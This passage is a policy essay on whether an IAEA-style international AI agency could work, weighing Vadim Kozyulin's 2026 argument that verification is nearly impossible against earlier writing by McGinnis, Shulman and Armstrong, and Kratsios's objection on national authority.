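Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian scholar at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made the plainest case against an agency. His opinion is not official policy, though diplomats there probably hear it often. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), published on 5 October, he calls an AI equivalent of the IAEA unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He says the most advanced work may be secret, and AI has huge numbers of users, spreads quickly, often has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many other systems. He adds that the Pentagon knows how hard AI is to control.

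Most of this resembles McGinnis's argument from 2010, which was stronger then because nobody knew whether AGI would need a large and visible building. Kozyulin's points about users and products apply to finished models, while the recent designs for an agency start with the data centres that train them. His point about secrecy is more convincing, since even the optimists have no reliable way to find small clusters that a government wants to hide. His point about users will also matter more if the models already in circulation become able to do useful AI research.

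The American fear of falling behind is just as old. Bessent's remark about keeping the lead repeats McGinnis's argument against holding back alone, with China in place of "rogue nations". The early writers' problem of definition has also returned. Neither president defined the guardrails, and the alert channel has no published threshold.

Kratsios's objection, that an international body should have no authority over American AI companies however well it worked, is harder to find in the earlier literature. McGinnis, Miller, and Shulman and Armstrong mostly asked whether anybody could enforce an agreement and whether states would cheat. Satellites, better chips or automated inspectors might eventually resolve those doubts, but they would not resolve Kratsios's objection.
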